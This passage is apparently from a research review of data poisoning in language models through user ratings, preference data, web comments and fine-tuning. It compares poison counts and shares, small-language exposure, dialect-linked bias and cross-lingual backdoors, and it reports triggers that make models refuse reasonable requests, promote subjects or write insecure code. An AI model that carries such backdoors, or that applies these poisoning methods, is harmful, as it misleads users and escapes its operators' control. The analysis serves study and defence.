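The table gives the main results with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, the training method that uses single votes.

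| False content | Type of question | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 51–65%, up from 5% |
| Financial news | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 81%, up from 34% |
| Financial news | Multiple choice | 100 added to 10,000 honest ones | 73%, up from 34% |
| Insecure code | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
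| False facts | Open-ended | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |

Each multiple-choice question about the animal offered one true and one false option, so a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time. A rise from 5% to 51% therefore means the model lost its preference for the true answer. The 65% figure came from prompts that more closely resembled the later test questions, and it shows a moderate preference for the false answer.

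The financial stories were false but plausible, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index in one day. The unpoisoned model already chose them 34% of the time, so it was fairly undecided, and by Hillel and colleagues' own reasoning, votes have the most effect on an undecided model. The 73% result may therefore be weaker evidence about stories that a model confidently rejects. The researchers regard the high starting point as making their result conservative, since the attack had to work against a noisy background.

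The poisoned models kept their general abilities. Their scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning changed by at most a few points.

### Why open-ended answers are harder to change

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two sentences, so the open-ended tests are closer to ordinary use. In these tests, the researchers used training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with 10% to 40% of them poisoned. The model did not repeat the false claims and went back to the kind of answer it would have given before the attack. The false claims appeared only in a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, where they showed up in 16% of answers.

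Hillel and colleagues expect that a large enough number of false ratings would eventually overcome this resistance. They may be right, but a group that supplied half of an operator's feedback would be hard to overlook, and more than four in five answers in this test still left out the false claim.

Preference tuning can still teach a model false facts. In another test, an attacker with direct access to the training set paired ordinary questions with the false statements and marked those statements as approved. With 200 of the 2,000 examples poisoned, as before, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Attackers who can only vote on answers have less effect because they must first use a contrived prompt to get the model to state the claim, and much of what the model learns seems to stay tied to such prompts. If they could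 submit written corrections, they would not need the contrived prompt, so the same number of false submissions could do far more damage.

The effect was also much weaker under Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers. Hillel and colleagues poisoned 200 of 2,000 pairs and report poisoned answers to 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open-ended ones. They describe these effects as comparable to those of the single-vote method and conclude that the vulnerability does not depend on the training formula. The results point in the same direction, but 11% is about a fifth of the lowest multiple-choice result for the animal under the single-vote method, so an operator's choice of method could matter a great deal.

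A newer experiment helps explain the gap. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) mainly studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. Poisoning 2% to 10% of the examples gave attack success rates of 82% to 100%. In an appendix, they used DPO to try to make a model speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up, even if the user had not asked for an opinion. They poisoned 10% of the pairs and wrote the answers themselves. Negative remarks appeared in 30% of answers from Pythia-2.8B and 7% from Qwen2.5-7B, up from 1% for both.

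Yet after training, both models assigned a higher probability to the attacker's answer than to the alternative in about 99% of the poisoned pairs, compared with fewer than 7% before. Wu and colleagues suggest that the method's focus on relative preference may explain why the models didn't write the attacker's answers more often. Suppose the attacker's answer has a probability of one in a thousand and the rejected answer one in a hundred. If training cuts the rejected answer's probability to one in ten thousand, the attacker's answer becomes ten times as likely as the rejected one, but the model still writes it only once in a thousand attempts. The team ran each configuration once, so the difference between 30% and 7% could partly reflect chance.

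The MIT study also left out some obstacles a real campaign would face. A script assembled the poisoned examples from prompts and prepared statements, then attached the votes automatically. Nobody had to get the desired answers from a live service one at a time, and no operator limited the number of ratings per account or removed suspicious ones.

### Steering a model between answers it already gives

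The same 200 poisoned examples that failed to plant a false fact in open-ended answers led the model to write insecure code in 60% of its solutions. The insecure code switches off the check that a program has connected to the genuine website. Hillel and colleagues think this was easier because the model could already write such code and only had to become more likely to do so. The false fact required the model to make a claim about a made-up animal that nothing in its earlier training supported.

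One way to measure how far training must shift an answer's probability p is by the change in its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Raising the probability from 20% to 80% takes the log-odds from −1.39 to 1.39, an increase of 2.77. Raising it from one in a million to 50% takes an increase of 13.8, about five times as much. Voters also have few chances to approve a rare answer.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with a more powerful attacker, who could write new answers and add them to the training data as preferred ones. The researchers tried to make a model with 11 billion weights praise or criticise six subjects, including Pfizer, Coca-Cola, refugees and Planned Parenthood, the American provider of reproductive health care. They added 3,500 poisoned pairs to one dataset of 349,000 (about 1%) and 2,000 to another of 44,000 (about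 4.6%).

The model first learned to copy the preferred answers, including the poisoned ones. Then, in each of three rounds, it wrote 32 answers to each prompt, a poisoned reward model picked the best, and the developers trained the model on the chosen answers. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the remarks the attacker wanted became more common over the rounds and reached at least 10% of answers. By that standard, 18 of 24 attempts succeeded. In ten of the twelve attempts at praise, the model mentioned the subject favourably in at least 95% of its answers, often where the subject was irrelevant. Criticism was harder to teach, and in five cases it appeared in 3% of answers or fewer.

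The starting frequency mattered here too. Every attack succeeded if the model mentioned the subject in the desired tone in more than 5.3% of its answers before the reward model was used. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need a subject the clean model already mentioned about that often. Someone who can only vote faces a similar limit, because votes do not supply the example answers that teach the model to mention a new subject. The 5.3% figure is a rough guide at best, because it comes from a single model and a small set of attacks.

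This pattern supports the idea that politically contested questions are easier targets than invented facts, because a chatbot may already give more than one account of a disputed province. It would be much harder to use votes to make a chatbot describe a massacre that appears in no source. This is an inference, since none of these experiments tested a national narrative.

Contested questions may not be easy targets. Developers may train a model to present both sides of well-known disputes, and honest users on the other side will vote too. Of these experiments, the one by Wu and colleagues most resembles an attempt to add a political slant, because they tried to attach an opinion to a topic. They had limited success even though the attacker wrote the answers and controlled a tenth of the data.

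### Attackers who see or edit the training data

Earlier studies often report smaller poison shares or larger effects, but most gave the attacker powers that an ordinary voter lacks. The attacker in *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) was fairly close to a dishonest rater, since it could only reverse preference labels. The aim was to make a seven-billion-weight model write longer answers, which would raise costs for customers who pay by length. The method, RankPoison, picked pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, excluded those whose reversal would noticeably weaken the model's safety training, and reversed the labels on the remaining pairs whose answers differed most in length.

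Reversing 5% of the labels made the answers longer than the clean model's in 73% of cases, compared with 57% when the researchers chose labels at random from pairs where the shorter answer had won. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. Five percent of the full dataset of 330,000 pairs is about 16,500 labels. To choose the best ones, the attacker also had to see the whole dataset, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is a worst-case assumption, whereas a campaign's members see only the answers the service shows them.

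Choosing the right examples can matter more than adding more of them. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or feature. They intended a trigger phrase to make the model give harmful answers. They first trained a clean model and used it to find the most influential examples, then reversed the labels on those examples and added the trigger to the prompts.

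With this method, Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to poison only 0.5% of a dataset of 42,537 examples, or about 212. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned Llama 2 model's answers on a five-point scale. The answers scored 3.4 after five passes through the data, compared with 2.3 when the 212 examples were chosen at random. The researchers contrast the 0.5% with the about 4% that earlier work had needed under Proximal Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model.

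An outsider would struggle to repeat this on a private model. The most influential examples for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the two other models in the study, so an attacker could not rely on a substitute model to find them. The attack was also far less efficient without a trigger. To make the model harmful in general, the researchers had to poison as much as 25% of the data even when they chose the examples carefully, and they consider that share impractical. But general harmfulness is a broad goal, and planting a single false claim might require a different share.

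The same share of poisoned data can affect models very differently. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 open models with up to 32 billion weights in *POISONBENCH*. In one attack, they edited 3% of the preferred answers in a dataset to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and added a trigger phrase to the prompts. Averaged over the four subjects, the attack raised the frequency of these mentions by less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9b and by about 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b. Within a single model, Llama-3-8b, the increase was about 6 points for Tesla and 86 for Trump. With a different trigger, the increase for Tesla was 97 points. Larger models were more resistant in some families and more vulnerable in others.

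Their second attack reversed the preferences in 5% of another dataset so that the model would perform worse when the trigger appeared. Helpfulness fell sharply in all 22 models, while truthfulness and honesty were less affected. This attack resembles an attempt to make a chatbot serve a rival community badly. Ratings might produce a similar effect if features of the rivals' dialect could replace the trigger phrase, but Fu and colleagues did not test a dialect.

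### Poison count or poison share?

One person could cast 100 or 200 votes. In the abstract of the 2026 version of their study, Hillel and colleagues conclude that a single user without special access can cause lasting changes across a whole system. But on a popular chatbot, those votes would probably be a much smaller share of the feedback than the 1% to 10% used in most of the study's successful attacks. The conclusion depends on whether an attack's success is determined by the number of votes or by their share of the feedback.

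Suppose a group submits 400 false ratings. These would make up 10% of the data if the operator trains on 4,000 ratings, and 0.1% if it trains on 400,000. If the effect depends on the share of ratings that are false, the group would need 40,000 false ratings to have the same effect in the larger set, but if it depends on the number, 400 would be enough for either set.

Whether the number of false ratings or their share matters more depends largely on what the honest ratings are about. Suppose all 400 false ratings prefer the same false account of a border dispute to a true one, and 100 honest users comparing the same two answers prefer the true one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the false account leads by ln(400/100), or 1.39 points. Adding 396,000 ratings of recipes and homework answers hardly affects that lead, because they concern other questions. But if 1,600 honest users rate the border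 question instead of 100, the false account trails by 1.39 points, because the false ratings now make up 20% of the votes on that question instead of 80%.

The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters comes from pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

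The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned already trained models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the service that lets OpenAI's customers train their own versions. Customers supply the whole training set for that service, so the test does not show what votes from the public would do.

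These experiments do not show that 250 ratings can change any model. They involved backdoors, and a model learns little from clean data about a trigger that appears only in poisoned examples. In a border dispute, honest users may rate the same question, and their ratings could offset the false ones. The poisoned documents also averaged 1,680 tokens each, so each provided much more training signal than a thumbs-up.

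A mathematical model in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) separates the two situations. It treats the training data as N examples, a fraction ε of them poisoned, spread at random over P separate points. Each point receives on average N(1 − ε)/P clean examples and Nε/P poisoned ones. If N is small compared with P, most points receive no poisoned examples, and a few receive a single one, which may have few or no clean examples to counter it. If N is much larger than P, every point receives many examples of both kinds and the random differences average out, so the poisoned share is close to ε everywhere. An organised campaign can instead concentrate its votes on one point, where they may outnumber the honest votes even if ε is tiny.

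Hillel and colleagues' finding that success depended mainly on the number of false ratings is consistent with this. They suggest that the honest examples had little effect because most of them were unrelated to the false claims and could not cancel them out. Those examples were general-purpose ratings from UltraFeedback, which did not include many users defending the truth about the attacker's subject. In real feedback from a region, false ratings about a famous dispute would attract many opposing votes, while those about a little-known local official might attract none. A language with few users would also tend to have fewer honest ratings on any one subject.

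Fu and colleagues' results may look like evidence for share, because they found a log-linear relation between poison share and effect. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8b, their fitted formula is:

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41

Here f is the frequency of the mentions and r is the poison share. The formula gives a frequency of about 0.25% at a 1% share, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. The researchers conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but by their formula, raising r from zero to 0.1% would increase the frequency only from 0.06% to 0.07%.

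But Fu and colleagues varied the number of false ratings within one dataset, so the number and share rose together and the experiment doesn't show their separate effects. The formulas are also unreliable for some models. For Qwen-1.5-14b, its formula predicts that about 6% of answers will mention Tesla when 3% of the ratings are false, but the main experiment measured an increase of 65 percentage points.

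Theoretical work also suggests that a few hundred false ratings may not always be enough. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) reports that an analysis by Nika and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker who adds poisoned comparisons to an existing dataset may need a large number of them to corrupt preference training. The paper adds that an attacker who can only reverse existing labels has less freedom than one who can write new comparisons.

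Operators can change a group's share of the training data by how they select messages. Meta over-represented chatbot messages that had received hearts. If a group had left hearts on false answers, its share of the training data would have grown about a hundredfold. Its influence could therefore have been much greater than its share of all messages.

### What nobody has tested on a commercial system

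These studies lack several of the numbers a company would need to estimate its own risk. The models that researchers poisoned with false preferences had at most 32 billion weights, and the MIT team's had seven billion. Larger models were not consistently more resistant in Fu and colleagues' tests, so the results are not a sound basis for estimating the risk to the strongest commercial models.

The effect of combining rewards is also unknown. Hillel and colleagues trained their models directly on the votes, whereas OpenAI and Meta combined users' reactions with other reward signals. Those signals might suppress a false claim, or have no effect on it if they measure only tone and safety. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have private safeguards that outsiders cannot evaluate.

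It is also unclear how long a planted claim would last. Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. It gradually weakened as they continued to train the model on clean data, and how quickly depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Commercial models are trained further before and after release, which might weaken a false claim in the same way. But a group that kept voting could try to renew the claim with each update.

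An operator could measure much of this without waiting for an attack. It could copy its training data, add a known number of false ratings about a harmless invented subject, and run its normal filters and training on the copy. Repeating the test with different numbers of false and honest ratings on that subject would show how many false ratings it takes to change the operator's own model. The operator would not need to release the test model to the public.

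## Are small language communities easier to exploit?

Small languages look like easy targets because a few coordinated votes can make up a large share of their feedback. Suppose a group casts 200 coordinated votes for a false claim. If the operator has collected 2,000 votes in the group's language, the false ones make up 10% of that regional feedback. If the operator merges this feedback into a pool of about a million votes from all languages, they make up 0.02%.

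Pooling votes across languages removes much of the apparent advantage of attacking a small language community. In a pool of a million votes, 200 false votes in Danish make up the same share as 200 in French. Even if each language's votes are kept separate, the 10% figure may exaggerate the difference, because laboratory evidence suggests that the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share.

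The size of a language community still matters if the operator trains a separate model on that community's feedback, if few honest users vote on the same questions, if the operator gives small languages extra weight, or if few people can check the answers. Most of the evidence is indirect. One French government service provides real figures on ratings, while the takeover of Croatian Wikipedia and the experiments with web comments and dialect concern text rather than ratings.

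### Separate models and few honest votes

An operator may train a separate reward model for each language, or a separate adapter, which is a small set of weights added to an unchanged main model and used only for that language. The 2,000 votes then form the whole training set, so votes in other languages cannot dilute the false ones. This helps the attacker only to the extent that the attack depends on the share of false votes in the training set.

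Developers build models for single countries, as Akera and colleagues did for Uganda, or for single languages. *BYOL* (2026) describes separate models for Māori and for Chichewa, a language of Malawi and its neighbours. Such projects can start with very little local material. The Aya Dataset, a public collection of prompts and answers written by people, has 204,000 examples in 65 languages but only 688 in Chichewa. If someone added 200 false examples to those 688, the false ones would make up 23% of the Chichewa examples.

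The developers of the Chichewa model added translations from five larger languages, which brought this part of their training data to 10,884 examples. The same 200 false examples would then make up about 2%. But examples translated from Italian or French are unlikely to mention a Malawian election, so they would dilute false claims about it without contradicting them.

For ratings, the best public figures come from compar:IA, a French government website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that it had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. They counted 357,842 prompts in French and 1,240 in Danish. If Danish users voted as often as everyone else, they had cast about 500 votes, and another 200 from an organised group would have made up 29% of the new total.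 For French, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) counted 137,293 votes with a clear winner in a July 2026 release of the data, so another 200 would have made up 0.15% of the new total.

The service is expanding to Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's registry of open public software. Termignon and colleagues aim for tens of thousands of votes in each new language. At 20,000 votes, the group's share would fall to 1%, so a new language is most exposed while it has few votes.

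The service requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers, which would make it hard to tell whether 200 votes came from 200 people. It publishes the votes for others to use but does not train a chatbot itself. In a survey of would-be users, about a third of the 25 respondents said they had used the data to train models. Termignon and colleagues report no attempt to manipulate the votes.

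The number of honest votes on the attacker's subject probably matters more than the size of the whole stream. Suppose one honest vote in 500 concerns a particular border dispute. The 2,000-vote stream contains 1,800 honest votes, so about four concern the dispute, and the 200 false votes outnumber them by roughly 50 to one. A stream of a million votes would contain about 2,000 honest votes on the dispute, ten times the number of false ones. The 200 false votes form a majority on any subject that accounts for less than about 11% of the honest votes in the small stream, or less than about 0.02% in the large one.

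This calculation assumes that both communities care equally about the dispute. People in a small nation may care far more about its border than speakers of a world language do, so more of them would turn out to vote honestly. An organiser would also have fewer people to recruit there, though this may not matter much, since the pranksters who altered Facebook's Spanish interface in 2010 apparently did not need to know much Spanish.

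### Extra weight for small languages

A model trained on a million votes in one language and 2,000 in another will see the smaller language in only 0.2% of its examples. Developers who want it to perform well in both may show it the smaller language more often, which is called upsampling. One possible rule is to draw examples from each language in proportion to the square root of the number of votes, n. The influence of a single vote is then proportional to:

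√n / n = 1/√n

Each vote has a relative weight of 1/44.7 in the language with 2,000 votes and 1/1,000 in the language with a million, so a vote in the smaller language counts about 22 times as much. If these are the only two languages, the smaller one supplies 4.3% of the training examples, and the group's 200 votes supply 0.43% instead of 0.02%. If the developer gave both languages equal shares of the training examples, each vote in the smaller one would count 500 times as much.

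Upsampling gives honest votes in that language the same boost. If 300 honest users have voted against the false claim, they still outnumber the group by three to two. Upsampling is dangerous on subjects where hardly anyone else has voted, because it magnifies a one-sided record. Even so, a model probably learns less from seeing the same vote 22 times than from 22 votes on differently worded answers.

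OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have published accounts of their feedback training, but these do not give weights by language, so outsiders cannot tell whether a Danish vote counts for more than an English one. Developers do favour small languages in other training data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a Swiss open model, describes how the developers tried to improve translation into Romansh, a Swiss national language with six varieties. An earlier version of the model had trouble keeping the varieties apart, so the developers added 5,000 examples of each to the training mix. A fixed quota gives the most weight per example to whichever variety has the least text. The developers prepared the Romansh translations, so an outsider could not simply vote on them. But an operator that set a similar quota for user ratings would increase the influence of its smallest groups of voters.

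### Fewer reviewers and weaker filters

People can notice that an answer is wrong only if they can read it. OpenAI's expert testers could not have sensed ChatGPT's sycophancy in a language they didn't know. Chatbot operators rarely publish how many moderators or native-speaking evaluators they employ for each language. They probably employ fewer for Chichewa than for French, but the size of the gap is unknown.

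There is better evidence on automatic filters. *TuBA* (2024), a study of backdoors in multilingual models, reports that developers have built most data filters for widely used languages and that these filters cannot effectively clean text in smaller ones. In some collections of web text in small languages, only a tiny fraction of the sentences is usable, which makes malicious text harder to spot among the junk. *Backdoor Attack on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) notes that one way to find poisoned sentences is to have a language model flag those that look unnatural, but this requires a good model of the language, which small languages rarely have.

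Both papers concern training text. Filters for votes may depend less on language, because an operator can check when votes arrived and how old the accounts are without reading the conversation. However, small samples make statistical detection harder, and the operator still needs a person or a model that knows the language and the country to judge whether the voters approved a false answer.

### How a small group took over Croatian Wikipedia

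A group can take control of a Wikipedia language edition when its community has few people to check one another. Volunteers write Wikipedia's articles, and each edition chooses its own administrators, who can block other users. A group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition from 2011 to 2020. A 2021 assessment by the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, concluded that the group apparently consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies" (quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*).

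The group rewrote history in favour of the Croatian far right. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2024) gives the example of Jasenovac, a camp run by the Ustasha, the fascist regime that killed hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and dissidents during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions of Wikipedia called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave the low death tolls of known deniers the same standing as historians' work.

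An anonymous outside expert wrote the Foundation's assessment. In *Croatian Wikipedia*, an article for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, Smallbones (2021) reported that the expert traced the takeover partly to the creation of separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions alongside the original Serbo-Croatian one. Speakers can understand all four, so editors could choose the edition that matched their politics, and each new edition lost the disagreement that usually keeps articles balanced. The Croatian edition had few editors, whose views were too similar. Its administrators also used Sybil accounts, which Wikipedia editors call sockpuppets.

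This explanation leaves open why nobody captured the Serbian and Bosnian editions, which came out of the same split. To find out, Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people in 2022, including editors and administrators from the Croatian and Serbian editions and volunteers who work across Wikipedia. The table gives the size of each edition, with monthly averages since 2016 for the number of editors and of devices used to read each edition.

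| Edition | Articles | Active editors | Reading devices | Captured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million | No |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million | Yes |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million | No |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million | No |

A small number of editors is not enough to explain the takeover, because the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions would then have been taken over first. Kharazian and colleagues argue that these editions were not worth taking over. Both had fewer readers, and the Serbo-Croatian edition attracted people who were tired of national quarrels. One interviewee called it a place for "outcasts", and another described it as invisible to most Croatian internet users. Nationalists had more to gain from the Croatian and Serbian editions, which had large audiences receptive to national stories.

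The Serbian edition resisted partly because its founders shared power early. One founder recalled offering administrator rights to editors who stayed for a month, and letting those who stayed for two appoint other administrators. This brought in people who disagreed, and an editor described a roughly even split between liberals and right-wingers. On the Croatian edition, a second generation of administrators took over between 2005 and 2007. For a time, one of them was practically the only active user who could appoint others. The group coordinated in private chats and gave friends the tools for investigating sockpuppets. One interviewee said that one of those friends later fabricated evidence to protect a leader.

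Written rules also helped the Serbian edition. Users could vote on administrators only if their account had been active for at least three months and had a certain number of recent edits, which made it harder to swing an election with new accounts. The rules also set out how to remove an administrator. The Croatian edition had no such procedure and no settled policy on blocking, so administrators could silence critics almost at will. Many honest editors left, which strengthened the group's control. Serbia also had a local Wikimedia organisation, whose public work brought outside scrutiny.

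These explanations come from interviewees, most of whom opposed the takeover. None of the three researchers speaks the languages fluently, and two former Croatian administrators they contacted did not reply. Four editions are too few to separate the effects of openness, rules and audience. But other cases support the view that small size is not the main cause. Kharazian and colleagues cite reports of similar problems on the Azerbaijani, Chechen and Hindi editions, and on the Japanese edition, whose language has well over a hundred million speakers. In 2021 the Foundation banned several administrators of the Chinese edition over concerns about infiltration.

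Unlike Croatian Wikipedia's administrators, ordinary chatbot users cannot block one another or delete opposing votes. The closer parallel is a company that relies on a few local reviewers to decide which complaints in a small language are valid. If those reviewers share a political aim, they can approve one another's judgements, and nobody at headquarters can read the results. A company would also have to watch for honest users leaving, because if a chatbot's answers in one language offend half the speakers and they stop using it, the remaining votes will come increasingly from people who like the answers.

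### Filling a small language's web pages

Captured articles can also reach a model as training text. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) notes that multilingual datasets often rely on Wikipedia more heavily than English ones do. The researchers studied an attack in which someone makes a false edit just before a dataset builder copies the site, so it enters the dataset even if volunteers soon remove it. They estimated the attack's success rate for 36 languages and found that non-English editions were often more vulnerable than the English one, because it was easier to predict when a given page would be copied. For some small editions, such as Slovak and Slovenian, their cautious method could establish only a very low minimum success rate.

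Comment sections offer a way in through the rest of the web. In July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted by a bot would end up in a model's pretraining data. They multiplied three probabilities:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first is the share of web pages with a comment section, which the researchers measured on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web. The second is the chance that a comment survives when software extracts the text from the page. The third is the chance that the page then passes the filters for format, language and quality. The researchers replaced existing comments with their own in saved copies of pages, without posting on real sites, and ran those copies through the process.

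A bot can make up for an overall chance of 0.13% by trying many pages. It would have to try roughly 190,000 to place 250 poisoned documents, which were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

Graf and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to statements favouring the chosen company. For the largest model, the share rose from 52.5% to 71.5% when the planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, and to 63.7% when it made up 0.001%. Most of the effect disappeared after ordinary training on example conversations. The largest model trained on 0.1% planted text then favoured the chosen company in 54% of cases, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model.

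Graf and colleagues suggest that an attacker could more easily saturate the web text of a lower-resource language, one with little text available for training. Arithmetic supports this, since 1,000 planted pages would be 1% of a language with 100,000 pages in the crawl but 0.001% of one with 100 million. However, they did not test the idea, and their filters discarded pages that were not in English.

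Their figures also suggest a limit. If the English rates applied to a language with 100,000 pages, a bot that tried every page would place only about 130 documents, so the attacker might run out of pages before reaching the 250 that were enough for the backdoor. If weaker filters let through every page with an extracted comment, the bot could place about 2,400. An attacker could also publish new pages instead of relying on comment sections. Whether a small language is easier to poison in this way therefore depends heavily on the quality of its filters.

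### Poisoning tied to a dialect

A dialect can expose a community to poisoning even within a language as large as English. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) trained small open models on ordinary questions and answers mixed with a few poisoned examples. Each poisoned example paired a question in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) with an answer that expressed a racist stereotype. The researchers then asked the models questions in AAVE and in standard American English, and scored the answers with Detoxify, a program that detects toxic language. The table gives the scores for two versions of Llama 3.2, with one and three billion weights, where higher scores mean more toxic answers.

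| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | 1B, AAVE | 1B, standard | 3B, AAVE | 3B, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | about 4,000 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 40 | about 4,000 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 200 | about 4,000 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

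With 200 poisoned examples, answers to questions in the dialect were more toxic than answers in standard English in every case, usually by a wide margin. Two other models showed the same gap with 200 poisoned examples among 15,000 clean ones. Mistral-7B's toxicity score rose from 1.0 to 20 in the dialect but only from 0.4 to 0.5 in standard English. The poisoned Llama models also produced racial slurs that appeared nowhere in the poisoned examples, which suggests the training had weakened their general safeguards.

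The researchers' broader conclusions are less well supported. The three-billion-weight model scored higher than the smaller one in only three of the six poisoned conditions, which is weak evidence for their claim that larger models amplify the effect more. The results also do not settle whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more. When the researchers kept the 200 poisoned examples and used nearly four times as much clean data, the smaller model became far more toxic in the dialect and the larger one far less. Swings this large suggest that chance played a considerable part.

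The attacker in this experiment wrote both the questions and the answers, so the numbers describe amounts of text rather than votes. The experiment still shows that poisoning can affect one group of speakers while leaving others mostly untouched. An operator that tested the poisoned Mistral model only in standard English would have seen almost no change.

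## Does poisoning in one language affect users of other languages?

It can, but the extent varies greatly between models. Researchers who poisoned GPT-4o's training examples in French alone changed its answers in all 12 languages they tested. When other researchers tried a similar attack on smaller models, it affected only the poisoned language. When behaviour a model learned in one language appears in another, researchers call it cross-lingual transfer.

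Both attacks were laboratory experiments. The attacker wrote example answers, which gives far more control than voting does. The evidence on ratings and other rewards is less direct and comes from harmless preferences, maths puzzles and an odd habit that ChatGPT developed in 2025. A poisoned model might also misbehave in only one language, which could be harder for a company to notice.

### Why training in one language can change another

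A multilingual model uses mostly the same weights for all its languages. It turns the words of a sentence into long lists of numbers, called representations, which tend to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) reports that translations of the same prompt have similar representations, especially in a model's middle layers. In this privacy study, English prompts that made a model reveal memorised personal details often still worked when translated, and did so more often in models with stronger multilingual abilities.

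A simplified calculation shows why similar representations matter. Suppose a model scores a possible answer by multiplying the question's representation, h, by a list of weights, w:

score = w · h

Rewarding the answer to a question in language A adds a small multiple of that question's representation, h_A, to the weights w, which become w + ηh_A, where η is the step size. The score of the same answer to a question in language B, with representation h_B, then changes by η(h_A · h_B). If the two representations have the same length, the change in B equals the change in A multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the representations, so a cosine of 0.9 gives language B 90% of the effect. Real models have many layers that all change at once, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

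Models also have components that specialise in particular languages, according to research that *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reviews. If training mainly changes the components for one language, the new behaviour could be limited to that language.

### Experiments with poisoned example answers

In *TuBA*, researchers trained BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion weights, on 5,000 example questions and answers in each of 12 languages. They poisoned a fifth of the examples in Spanish and Indonesian, or 3.3% of the total. Each poisoned question ended with the trigger "I like this topic." in the question's language. In one version of the attack, the answer mentioned Pan American Airways, a defunct airline. The researchers then translated the trigger and tested it in every language.

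The airline's name appeared in at least 97% of answers in English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Chinese, although nobody had poisoned the examples in those languages. It appeared in no more than 2% of answers in German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The researchers attributed the gap to BLOOM's pretraining, which had not included the last five languages. Refusals in the user's own language appeared in 66% to 97% of answers in the first group and 2% to 32% in the second.

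The effect was stronger in GPT-4o. The researchers used OpenAI's service for customizing models to train GPT-4o on examples in a single language, and poisoned 20% of them to make the model refuse reasonable requests. Across the 12 languages, it refused in an average of 99.5% of tests after training on French examples and 99.7% after training on Chinese examples. However, all the training examples were in the poisoned language, whereas BLOOM was also trained on thousands of clean examples in ten others. BLOOM's training is closer to that of a company that pools feedback from many languages.

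GPT-4o also almost always refused when the trigger was the name Obama or any question about sports, rather than a fixed sentence. This makes the result more relevant to political campaigns, because a group trying to change what a chatbot says about a border dispute would want the effect to appear whenever someone raised the subject.

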